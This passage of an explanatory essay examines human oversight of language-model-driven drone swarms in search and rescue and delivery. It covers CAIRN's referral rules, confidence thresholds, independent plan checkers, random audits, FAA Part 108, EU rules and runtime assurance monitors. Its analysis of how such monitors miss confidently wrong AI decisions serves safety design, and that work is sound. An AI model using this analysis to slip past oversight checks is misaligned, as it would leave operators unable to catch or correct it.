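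In stage 6, the system lists safety, ethical and legal concerns, such as a route through prohibited airspace. In stage 7, it decides whether to involve a person and drafts the question. In stage 8, it displays the question and waits for the answer. It then updates its beliefs about the five search strategies (stage 9) and assigns drones to the tasks (stage 10).

Three rules determine whether the system asks a person. One depends on how strongly the system favours a single strategy. In an example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, sweeping the region has a probability of 65% and no other strategy exceeds 12%. A drone may act alone within the region search or switch to it, but it needs approval to switch away. In another example, four strategies lie between 21% and 23% and following contours is at 12%. A drone may then switch among the top four if it notifies the operator, and it needs permission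 only for the contour search. Giving a drone more freedom when the system is less sure can make sense, because if four strategies look about equally good, a wrong choice among them does little harm on average, and the operator may have no better basis for choosing.

The next rule weighs a task's expected value against the resources it takes. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree. If a task would take too many resources for its expected value, the drone puts the picture and location in a queue, where a person or the swarm's planner can approve the task. The last rule applies in stage 6, where separate language models act as "advocates" for safety, ethics and the regulations. If they can't agree on a plan, it goes to the operator.

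Oversight therefore has two phases. Before a decision, the drone holds back any step that the rules flag and shows the operator the picture, the plan, the reasons and the likely drawbacks. During the flight, the operator can see what each drone is doing, open the reasons for any decision and intervene, even without a request from the system. This second phase can catch problems that the first misses, but only if the operator notices them without a prompt. A safety envelope of hard limits on things like height and battery reserve applies throughout.

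### How a wrong relevance score spreads

The factor 1 + γ, by which CAIRN multiplies the probability of a strategy that a clue supports, depends on three scores:

γ = λR + (1 − λ)(μC₁ + (1 − μ)C₂)

where R is the clue's relevance, C₁ is the confidence that the system has identified the object correctly, and C₂ is its confidence in what the object implies. The weights λ and μ lie between 0 and 1. Take R = 0.8, C₁ = 0.8, C₂ = 0.4 and both weights at 0.5:

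γ = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7

If searching along trails had a probability of 0.30, it rises to 0.30 × 1.7 = 0.51 before rescaling. The other strategies still add up to 0.70, so the new total is 1.21 and the rescaled probability is 0.51/1.21, or about 0.42.

Suppose the missing cyclist rode a red bicycle and the clue is the blue bicycle that the model gave contradictory answers about. If CAIRN answers correctly and drops the clue, trail search stays at 0.30. If it answers incorrectly and scores the bicycle as above, trail search rises to 0.42. In that case, if region search had been leading at 0.35, it falls to 0.29, and the swarm puts trail search ahead of it because of an unrelated bicycle.

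The error spreads beyond one number because the next stages build a plan on the model's reasons for finding the bicycle relevant. It can also affect when the system asks for help. Stage 7 runs before the beliefs change, so CAIRN tests the first mistaken switch against the old beliefs, and a person may well see it. But two more mistakes of the same size would raise trail search from 0.42 to 0.55 and then to 0.68, making it more dominant than region search was in the 65% example. From then on, drones could join the mistaken trail search without approval, while a drone with a good reason to leave it would need approval.

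If the drones searched the trails without success, CAIRN would lower the figure, but only after they had covered a minimum share of the area, for instance 60%. The figure would then fall from 0.42 to about 0.23. By then the drones would have used much of their battery power in the wrong place.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds confidence to relevance, so a clue that hardly matters can still shift the search. With the same confidence figures and a "low" relevance of 0.1, γ is 0.35, which raises trail search from 0.30 to 0.37. Multiplying relevance by confidence would give a γ of only 0.06. The group chose the weights and many of the probabilities by its own judgement and says they need more testing.

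### What the group simulated and what it flew

The 2025 tests used seven missing-person profiles, 20 clues and three places. In the mission that Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe most fully, seven simulated drones searched for a girl in the Rocky Mountains. They found a doll, which the system judged relevant, and a pair of spectacles, which it dismissed. One drone inspected a red object in a tree and ruled it out. When another found a red hat at the lake, the evidence wasn't strong enough for the system to change the strategy automatically, so it alerted a person, who confirmed the change. A drone then found the girl on the shore.

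This demonstrates that the parts work together, but the simulator left out take-off and collision avoidance, and the group had prepared descriptions of the clue pictures in advance. The group reported no success rate over randomized missions and no comparison with an ordinary grid search. The pipeline was also slow for a system meant to save time. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so stages 3 to 7 would take between two and a half and four minutes, longer than many operators would need to look at a photograph themselves.

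That delay has already shrunk. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a shorter pipeline from the same group, which took an average of 12 seconds per clue. It classified relevance correctly in 57 of 60 cases and rejected all ten irrelevant clues, though ten out of ten is still compatible with an error rate of up to about a quarter. In all three mistakes, it dismissed a relevant clue. A bird blocked the view in one picture, and elsewhere the model failed to identify the significance of campfire smoke. The model, GPT-4o, was far weaker than those available in late 2026, so these figures probably understate what such a pipeline could now do.

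The group has flown its onboard computer on two types of large multirotor, and *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios* (Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2025) reports that DroneResponse used a specially trained vision model to find a seven-foot plane lost in a cornfield. None of these flights tested CAIRN's reasoning. The group aimed to deploy CAIRN on physical drones by autumn 2025, but the follow-up paper, from an April 2026 conference, still lists trials of the complete system on physical drones as future work.

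### Fire crews and medical flights

Field evidence on supervision comes from other teams, and most of it concerns attitudes or routine flights. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) reports on two exercises with volunteer fire departments in Switzerland, one simulating a building fire and the other a forest fire. They took place in autumn 2022, before language-model planners were common. The 95 participants included 67 firefighters, and the team held 50 interviews afterwards, half with fire service members and half with bystanders and people playing victims.

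A large drone surveyed the scene while a small one searched for victims. They were in the air a minute after the alarm, and the crews took another 15 to 20 minutes to arrive. Participants believed the drones were autonomous, but hidden operators controlled them, a method known as "Wizard of Oz".

Many participants preferred semi-autonomous drones that would suggest options and leave the final decision to a firefighter. For important decisions, this is closer to approving the drone's suggestions than to supervising the drone. Commanders worried about information overload, and one wanted an extra team member to handle the video and messages. A firefighter worried that crews would stop checking for themselves because they would think, "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything. It's fine."

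Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, found a similar preference in interviews with Thai firefighters, who often wanted a dedicated drone pilot to interpret the information. One coordinator said automated alerts could be ambiguous, so the team checked with the pilot before acting.

These are useful reports of what crews want. They can't show how well supervision works, because the Swiss drones relied on human judgement and the exercises didn't measure whether firefighters would catch a bad autonomous decision.

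*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) describes a study of working delivery flights in upstate New York. It compared 16 lower-autonomy flights within the pilot's visual line of sight with three higher-autonomy flights beyond it. The same two pilots, aged 41 and 43, flew all 19 flights in mild weather.

| Measure | More autonomous flights compared with the others |
|---|---|
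| Distance per unit of flight time | 20.6% higher |
| Deviation from course | 71% lower |
| Observers' average rating of the pilots' track-keeping | 5.4% lower |
| Observers' rating of situation awareness | Slightly higher, with top marks on all three flights |

The course figure is based on how much the aircraft's direction varied. The autonomous flights followed straight lines, while the others flew large loops in more wind, so the loops would have scored worse whoever was in control. The situation-awareness rating reflects how well the pilots monitored altitude, which is only part of situation awareness.

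With three autonomous flights, the study could easily have missed real differences. Its statistical power for the pilot measures, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, was between 19% and 61%. The researchers concluded that the flights didn't support their hypotheses that more autonomy improves operators' performance and awareness. The study also didn't test whether a pilot notices a bad decision and corrects it, which matters most for this view.

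### When the software doesn't ask

The main objection to supervision is that the software controls when the operator is consulted. If it misclassifies a clue with full confidence, the operator may never get a question. In CAIRN, a language model helps make that choice in stage 7, using outputs from earlier stages that may already contain the mistake.

Correction seems to work well once somebody has spotted a problem. In the simulated disaster searches of Ji and colleagues, the planner successfully replanned in 97% of the cases that operators flagged. Bringing the right cases to a person's attention is harder, but there are several ways to do so while relying less on the planner to identify them.

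**Fixed referral rules** require a person's decision for certain kinds of action, however confident the model is. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, say that drones should ideally have high autonomy for routine work, with rapid human intervention when risk or uncertainty grows. Yet in their prototype, the operator must preview and confirm every movement request the language-model software generates. This ensures that a person is consulted even when the model is confident, but it brings back much of the waiting. A narrower rule could cover only dropping a package or leaving the assigned search area. Such a rule works best when ordinary code can check its trigger, such as a position on a map. A rule like "Ask about every important clue" would leave the language model to decide which clues are important.

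**Uncertainty thresholds** send a decision to a person when the model's uncertainty score is too high. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) formalizes this rule with a threshold τ. The robot acts alone if its uncertainty u is at or below τ and otherwise defers. A lower τ means fewer mistakes among the actions the robot takes alone, but more requests for help.

This only works if the uncertainty score is higher for wrong decisions than for right ones. Suppose the software misjudges 10 of 100 clues and refers the 20 with the highest scores to the operator. With a good score, those 20 might include eight of the mistakes, while with a score unrelated to whether decisions were right, they would include two on average. In the Košice trials, the model's average stated confidence was the same for failed and successful flights, so a threshold on it would have been close to useless.

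Asking the model the same question several times can give a better signal. If it answers "yes" half the time, as it might have done with the bicycle, three answers will differ 75% of the time, and the system can then refer the clue to a person. But if it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, three answers will differ only about 14% of the time.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) lets the operator set two confidence thresholds. If a detection exceeds the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it exceeds only the lower one, the drone scans the area again and sends an alert that expires after a time, so a busy operator can ignore it. If the second scan doesn't raise the confidence enough, the drone dismisses the detection. This protects the operator's attention, but the drone could dismiss a faint trace of a real person without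 anyone having looked at it. In late 2025, *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) noted that few systems used model uncertainty to determine when a person should step in. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) goes further and trains the policy that decides when to ask, so that it adapts to the robot's progress and to how past interventions turned out.

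A separate program can also check the plan. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues built one that estimates where the missing person is likely to be from the last known position, the time since then, the terrain and the features that lost people tend to follow. It accepts a proposed search area that ranks high enough, sends borderline cases to a person and rejects the rest. For clues in plausible places, it accepted 53% of the plans, referred 43% and rejected 5%. For remote clues, it accepted 26%, referred 30% and rejected 44%. These figures don't measure how many of the accepted plans were bad.

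The checker approved more plans once it took the new clue into account. But it takes a clue into account whenever the language model rates its relevance as medium or higher. If the model wrongly rated the blue bicycle as relevant, the checker would be more likely to approve a search around it. Although the check is independent of the model's plan, it still depends on the model's reading of the clue, which was the source of the error in the bicycle example.

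**Random checks** avoid this dependence because a person reviews a sample of the decisions the software made alone, regardless of its confidence. CAIRN's ten stages don't include random checks. The later pipeline lets operators review the clues it has dismissed, and they could have caught the campfire smoke this way, but the review is optional and a busy operator may skip it.

Random checks are a weak safeguard within a single mission. If a person reviews a random 10% of the decisions and the software has made three mistakes without flagging them, there is about a 27% chance that the sample includes at least one. The checks are more valuable over many missions because they help estimate the software's error rate. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, assuming that the reviewers can recognize a mistake and that conditions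 stay similar. A team can do this review after the flight, so it doesn't delay a rescue.

All these remedies compete for the operator's attention. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but cause "attention tunneling", in which the operator focuses on the alert and misses everything else. An operator answering a question about one clue is less likely to notice that a drone is searching the wrong valley.

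## The case for one person answering for a whole fleet

Delivery companies argue that nobody needs to watch a drone that can reliably fly its route without help. The operator's limited attention can then go to things that no single drone can detect, such as a storm front, a helicopter about to cross the delivery area, or a fault that has appeared on three aircraft in an hour. One person can do this for ten drones almost as easily as for one.

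As a rough calculation, suppose one flight in a thousand needs a person's help and each flight takes ten minutes. A pilot with one drone oversees six flights an hour, so one needs help about every 167 hours, or roughly every four working weeks. Few people could stay alert for that long. A pilot with ten drones has to help about every 17 hours, and two unrelated problems will hardly ever overlap.

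Some calls share a cause, though. When the wind picks up across a suburb, it affects all ten drones at once. If the operator needs a minute for each, the last one waits nine minutes.

### Ten drones and two commands

Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has organised its work this way for years. Wing (2022) described new remote operations centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas–Fort Worth area, where pilots do not focus on one aircraft. A Wing supervisor in effect has two commands, which are to pause departures and to order aircraft to land. Both can apply to many drones at once, so they suit a change in the weather much better than a joystick would. (Wing and Oregon State University have studied how many aircraft one such supervisor can handle.)

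In October 2026, MIT Technology Review profiled Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot at the delivery company Flytrex, under the title "Job titles of the future: Delivery drone air traffic controller". According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Profiles the Rise of Drone Delivery Pilots* (2026), he watches up to ten six-rotor drones at his busiest, each delivering within a three-mile radius. He follows each delivery from an operations centre through satellite positioning, lasers and other sensors, but doesn't fly the drones himself. He also coordinates with drones from Wing, Zipline and Amazon, which share their positions with Flytrex's over a common network so they can avoid each other.

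Flytrex requires its remote pilots to hold a federal drone licence and take a course of several weeks, so that they can take over a drone if they have to. Weather is the most common hazard. Wischnewsky recalled bringing a drone back safely after the wind rose seconds into its flight. His account illustrates the job well but is weak evidence for the ten-to-one ratio, because it involved a single drone that was still close to home.

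Flytrex's chief executive, Yariv Bash, told the Wall Street Journal that "you can prepare for 99.9 percent of situations," but that a long tail of very strange ones needs a human. Robitzki, in *High Stakes*, reported the remark alongside the view of experts at the time that airborne drones needed one person each. Flytrex has since moved to well over one drone per person. Bash's point still holds, because a busy fleet soon makes a thousand flights and so rare situations will still come up, but it supports having a person available more than it supports having one per drone.

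### What the American proposal asks of two people

Part 107, the existing US rule for small drones, allows one person to command only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the limit. That pilot is directly responsible for the flight, and DRONELIFE notes that this is true even when the pilot works for a company. Businesses have needed individual waivers or exemptions to fly beyond visual line of sight.

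On 7 August 2025 the FAA published Part 108, a proposed replacement for these case-by-case permissions. The agency writes that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", partly because nobody is on board to take control (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). The proposal replaces the pilot with two jobs, which the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* and Autonomy Global (2025) describe as follows.

| | Operations supervisor (section 108.305) | Flight coordinator (section 108.310) |
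|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Overall safety and security of the operation | Direct oversight of the aircraft in flight |
| What the person must do | Make sure that flights comply with the rules and the aircraft's limits, and that staff have proper training | Intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe |
| Limit on aircraft | None stated for the role | No more than the coordinator can manage safely, emergencies included |
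| FAA pilot certificate | Not required | Not required |

Each company would propose how many drones a coordinator handles, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case, with no fixed numerical limit. This is sensible in principle, because ten drones on fixed routes in calm weather are less work than three in a canyon. But it makes the limit depend on the company's evidence and how carefully the FAA examines it.

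The FAA's scrutiny would vary with an operation's size and risk. Lower-risk operations, with limits on fleet size, weight and scope, would need only a permit, which the FAA says it could issue promptly. Permits could cover civic work, including public safety, among other uses. Larger or riskier operations would need an operating certificate, and the company would have to run a safety management system (a standing process for finding and reducing hazards) and a training programme.

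The proposal calls for "simplified user interaction", in which the coordinator has no joystick but gives high-level commands, and the aircraft works out how to carry them out. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected because this effectively rules out traditional piloting. There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since someone who takes manual control of one aircraft stops supervising the other nine, and a coordinator who almost never flies by hand will probably do it badly. But the restriction also removes a fallback when the automation fails. In *Part 108*, Drone U asks the FAA to keep a manual override for degraded conditions.

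DroneXL (2025) also published a counter-proposal that would leave most of Part 108 in place and add a separate pathway for low-risk flights. A certificated pilot would stay in command of each flight, either flying by hand or using a simple pre-programmed route such as a mapping pattern. This would suit small inspection and rescue teams, who often need to look behind a particular tree or under a bridge and have no fleet to supervise.

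### From the pilot's licence to the company's

Part 108 would also change who answers for a flight. Commercial UAV News describes this as a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability, because the company would have to make sure everyone involved in a mission is qualified. AUVSI, the drone industry's main trade association, welcomes the change in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* and argues that the two named roles make accountability clear.

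There is a good argument for holding the company legally responsible for its whole fleet. The company chooses the aircraft, the routes, the number of drones per person and the length of the shift, while a remote pilot chooses almost none of these. Legal responsibility gives the company a reason to make these choices well.

A coordinator without a personal certificate is less able than a certified pilot to resist a manager who wants a flight to go ahead in bad weather, because the pilot can point out that they could lose their certificate. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, wants a higher bar of accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. Dispatching is the closest precedent for fleet supervision. A dispatcher at a US airline looks after many flights at once, holds a federal certificate, and shares responsibility with each flight's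 captain for planning and delaying it, but that captain is on board the aircraft.

Descriptions of the new jobs leave some doubt about who has final authority. AirData, a company that sells fleet-management software, describes the operations supervisor as the final authority over all the aircraft, while Pilot Institute, a training school, compares the flight coordinator to a traditional pilot in command. A company will need a written rule, set in advance, for whose decision stands if a coordinator wants to land the fleet and the supervisor wants to keep flying.

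The proposal would at least produce better data than the United States has now. Operators would report total flight hours for each drone, unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone somewhere it isn't authorised to be, and property damage above $500. Many of these events don't meet the federal definition of an accident.

None of this is law yet. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication to issue a final rule, which made the deadline 7 December 2026. The agency missed it, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, where it had been under review since 10 July. AUVSI called for immediate publication because operators had planned around the timetable.

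### Aircraft that nobody at the desk can see

The fiercest objections come from pilots of low-flying crewed aircraft. Their objections concern right of way and are directly relevant to what a fleet supervisor can do.

Part 108 drones would have to detect, avoid and give way to all "cooperating" aircraft, meaning those that broadcast their position electronically, for example by ADS-B. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), a crewed aircraft that broadcasts nothing would have to give way to the drone under certain circumstances. There are exceptions around airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around larger airports (Classes B and C), and over the most densely populated areas.

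An aircraft without the equipment might not appear on the drone's sensors or the coordinator's screen, so its pilot would have to avoid the collision by eye. If the pilot of a crop-spraying plane flying at 60 m/s spots a drone 400 m ahead, they have less than seven seconds to avoid it, and they would probably not see something so small until it was closer.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the current principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft generally gives way, and to require drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. AOPA argued for this jointly with associations of agricultural pilots, helicopter operators and aerial firefighters. Jim McClay, AOPA's director of airspace policy, said that pilots already accept the duty to see and avoid other aircraft and that drone operators should share it.

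A second dispute is over "shielded" areas within 50 feet of structures, where drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft and would face looser requirements to detect them. Helicopters fly this close to inspect power lines, although the reasoning behind the rules is presumably that few aircraft do. In *Part 108*, the trade association Vertical Aviation International (VAI) says that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures.

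Supporters of the proposal reply that flying at different heights keeps drones and crewed aircraft apart. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation argued this in a comment to the FAA, and the drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet. The argument is reasonable for airliners and most private flying, but it is weak for utility helicopters, as VAI's figures show, and for firefighting aircraft, which also work at those heights. Her comment also cites Canada, which has already moved ahead with routine flights beyond visual line of sight. But Canada did so with new certifications for pilots as well as operators, so its example doesn't support dropping the pilot's certificate.

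The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has added to the doubts. Ryan reports that the GAO found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A fleet supervisor depends on these two things most. Someone who cannot see the sky knows about other traffic only through data links, and somebody has to decide in advance what each aircraft does when those links fail.

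The FAA reopened its comment period in January 2026 to ask for more views on electronic broadcasting and right of way, so it plainly regards the question as unsettled. It has also started a new phase of its drone integration programme, which will examine drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). These trials could supply evidence about mixed traffic, but the results will arrive after many of the design choices in Part 108 are final.

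### The European route

European regulators consider a flight's risk first, then who or what controls it. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight need no authorisation. For riskier flights, which EU law puts in the "specific" category, the operator normally carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) and submits it to the national authority.

SORA scores the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. A drone up to 3 m across, flying at up to 35 m/s, scores 3 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre and 6 over a suburb with a few thousand people per square kilometre. The operator can lower the score with measures such as a parachute. SORA then combines the ground score with an air risk class, from a (lowest) to d, for the risk of meeting other aircraft. The result is an assurance level from I to VI. In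 air risk class b, a ground score of 3 gives level II and 6 gives level V. The higher the level, the stronger the evidence the operator must supply about its equipment, procedures and staff.

SORA works well for delivery, where the main danger is to people underneath, but it is less informative about a search. An empty mountainside gets a low ground score because nobody is there, and the branches, gusts and poor reception that make the flight difficult hardly affect the result. Helicopters do affect it, since a flight in air risk class d needs level VI whatever is on the ground. SORA also doesn't measure the harm of overlooking a missing person.

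Many rescue flights fall outside the scheme. The EU's basic aviation regulation doesn't apply to search and rescue, firefighting or police flights that a member state carries out or controls in the public interest, unless that state chooses to apply it. National rules cover these flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drafted a scale for AI in aviation. It resembles Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation but is organised around how much authority the person keeps.

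| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited, and only after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

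One person supervising a fleet under an independent monitor fits level 3A and is close to level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Nobody can follow every aircraft in a large fleet closely enough for level 2B, so the supervisor needs alerts that show where to look. The arrangement is defensible because the monitor is independent. A separate, simpler program that checks position, height and battery can raise an alert even when the planner assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. Engineers call this kind of check runtime assurance. It still won't detect a mistake that stays within the limits it checks, such as searching the wrong valley.

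EASA's detailed guidance of March 2024 stopped at level 2, so the arrangement that delivery companies most want had the least developed guidance at the time.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE International, its American counterpart, are drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing and approving safety-related aviation products that contain machine learning. It sets requirements for the training data, the model and the testing. Because it is still a draft, a manufacturer can't yet rely on it to win approval. It also covers only models that engineers train before the flight and then freeze. A detector for landing sites fits that description quite well. A general-purpose language model used as a planner also has frozen weights, but a drone maker would probably struggle to show that it meets the standard, because the maker usually can't inspect the training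 data or list the situations in which the model has to work.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This last requirement is hard to meet for a drone in flight, because an aircraft will fall if it simply halts.

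The duty usually doesn't apply to drones directly. Annex I of the Act lists unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment among the products exempt from most of the Act. Instead, Article 108 (unrelated to the American Part 108) amends the aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14, so human oversight reaches drones through future aviation rules, in whatever form those rules give it. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal to turn the requirements into aviation specifications.

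Only the Act's design requirements carry over. Article 108 doesn't mention Article 26, which obliges organisations that *use* high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a fleet supervisor, this duty may matter more than the design requirements, since a well-designed stop button is of little use to someone who has 40 aircraft to watch or who needs a manager's permission to press it. Aviation law has its own rules on competence and staffing, but authorities would have to deliberately apply them to AI supervision.

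The special treatment also covers only AI that is high-risk because it is part of an aviation product. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including dispatching emergency services and setting priorities for dispatching them. Software that decides which valley a rescue team should go to might count as one of these uses, and both duties would then apply to it directly. It is unclear from the text whether assigning drones to search areas is "dispatching".

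### Oversight or blame

A person with two commands might be overseeing the aircraft, or might only be there to take the blame when one crashes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the second possibility a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame and protecting the technology, even with very little control over what happened. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

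A supervisor can usefully oversee a hazard only if they learn about it in time and have a command that would improve the situation. Only some of the hazards in a suburban delivery service meet both conditions.

| Hazard | Would the supervisor know in time? | Would pausing departures or ordering a landing help? |
|---|---|---|
| A storm approaches | Yes, from forecasts and wind readings | Yes |
| The same fault appears on several drones | Probably, after the first few | Yes, it keeps the rest on the ground |
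| A helicopter that broadcasts its position crosses the area | Yes | Often, though the drones should already be giving way |
| A crop-spraying plane that broadcasts nothing crosses the area | No | It might, if anyone knew |
| One drone drifts towards a power line | Unlikely, with nine others to watch | Only if the order comes within seconds |
| A child runs under a drone as it lands | Only if that camera happens to be on screen | No, a landing order makes it worse |

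The supervisor in this example oversees the service, but not the individual aircraft in the last three rows. Deciding whether to launch into doubtful weather, or whether three similar faults are a coincidence, is important work, and two commands are enough for it. It would be fair to hold the supervisor responsible for a launch into a forecast storm, but not for the power line.

Part 108 partly achieves this division by making the company answerable. The cap on aircraft per coordinator also helps, perhaps more than its vague wording suggests. If a coordinator could not cope with an emergency because of the other drones on the screen, that is evidence that the company assigned too many. However, the duty to intervene "if necessary" leaves open what the coordinator needs to have known, and after a crash it is always obvious that intervention was necessary.

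Records could settle many of these cases. The FAA's list of records operators must keep includes each flight's path and the name of the person assigned to it, so an investigator could work out how many drones that person was handling. The list doesn't include which alerts the coordinator received, when they appeared, or which commands the coordinator gave. Without those, an investigator can't tell whether the coordinator had any chance to act. A company that wants to treat its coordinators fairly could record all three at little cost.

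### Why a delivery route is not a disaster site

The reliability that justifies one supervisor for ten drones comes partly from the aircraft and partly from where they fly. The draft Part 108 rule would require an operator to get approval for the area it flies in, take off from designated sites with controlled access, ensure radio coverage and plan for its loss. A delivery company can survey a suburb once and fly over it thousands of times. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* similarly describes single-supervisor fleets under the draft as meant for routine, scheduled missions, such as those at electricity substations. Some of the experts it consulted found the draft inconsistent about when one person may supervise a fleet.

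A flood or wildfire removes many of the conditions the company relied on. The map may be wrong, the mobile network may be down, and helicopters may be working at the same height as the drones. Thousands of safe deliveries are therefore weak evidence of how the same aircraft would perform in a disaster.

The two commands, pausing and landing, are also safe defaults only where delay does little harm and the ground is known. In a suburb, pausing departures delays a lunch delivery, and landing usually puts the drone on a lawn or at a site the company has checked. In a flood, pausing a search may lead to a death, and a landing order can put the drone in the water.

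Search also requires more human decisions than delivery does. A delivery drone needs almost none when all goes well, but a search drone needs more the better it does its job, because somebody has to look at each promising clue. The calculation based on one call for help in a thousand flights therefore doesn't apply to search. If each of ten search drones finds something worth a two-minute look every 20 minutes, those looks take up all of the supervisor's time and leave none for monitoring the weather.

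How many drones one person can supervise depends more on whether the route is known than on whether the cargo is vital. Blood deliveries in Rwanda are safety-critical, but they fly repeatedly from the same bases to known hospitals, so one person could reasonably supervise many of them. A rescue service could do the same for part of its work. Once a crew has checked a landing site on each side of a blocked road and flown the route between them, one person can supervise several drones carrying water and medicine across it. People supervising the drones that search the hillside above would still each oversee fewer aircraft.

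## The case for fixed limits that neither person nor planner can cross

Approving moves, supervising drones and running a fleet all depend on a person or a planner making good decisions, and both make mistakes. Supporters of fixed limits want safety to depend instead on a few simple checks, such as a maximum height or a minimum distance from the ground, that apply to every command, whether a person or a planner issued it. Within those limits, the person and the planner can share the work in any way that suits the mission.

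A Notre Dame test flight in spring 2023 supports the case for fixed limits but also shows how they can fail. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) reports that one corner of the planned route crossed a geofence, a boundary that software is supposed to keep the aircraft from crossing. At the fence, the drone switched to a mode that keeps the aircraft level but leaves its height to the throttle stick. The supervising pilot had left the stick slightly above neutral, so the drone climbed to 734 feet, far above the legal limit of 400. The pilot lost track of where it was heading and reacted late. A working fence could have prevented this, but the pilot had not told the drone what to do if it reached one.

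### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance puts a simple, checkable monitor between a complex component and the aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general design, which works like this on a drone:

1. The complex component proposes a command. It may be a language model, a neural network or a person with a joystick.
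2. The monitor compares the drone's position, speed and other readings with the limits.
3. If the drone can stay within the limits, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch hands control to a recovery action, such as braking to a hover.
5. Control returns to the complex component once the drone meets a set condition.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the planner works internally, so a team can switch to a larger planner without making the monitor harder to verify or having to verify it again.

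The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha described it in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". The Boeing 777 already worked in a similar way. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a sophisticated controller alongside a secondary one based on the older 747, and the secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

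The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A drone that is still inside its fence may already be flying too fast to stop there, so a monitor that waits for the boundary will act too late. It has to switch while the drone is still *recoverable*, meaning that the recovery action can keep it within the limits from then on. For a multirotor flying straight at a fence a distance D away, the stopping formula gives the condition:

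D ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

A drone flying at 10 m/s, with a 0.2-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², needs at least 12 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can fly another metre between checks, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes adding a margin for this. If the satellite position could be off by 5 m, the monitor needs another 5 m, so it should start braking 18 m from the fence. At 5 m/s the total is only 9 m, so a slower drone can work much closer to the fence.

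A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its recovery action has to end in a circle that fits inside the fence. With any aircraft, if the monitor hands control back as soon as the drone is back within the trigger distance, the planner may fly it straight at the fence again, and control will switch back and forth between them. Some designs keep the recovery action running until a separate condition holds, for example until a person has looked at the problem. Others avoid the abrupt switch by changing the planner's command as little as possible, for example by cutting a request for 10 m/s to the fastest speed from which the drone can still stop before the fence.

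ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the idea into a framework for aviation. It adds a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must each meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The maker must therefore still produce rigorous evidence, but about a simple program instead of a language model.

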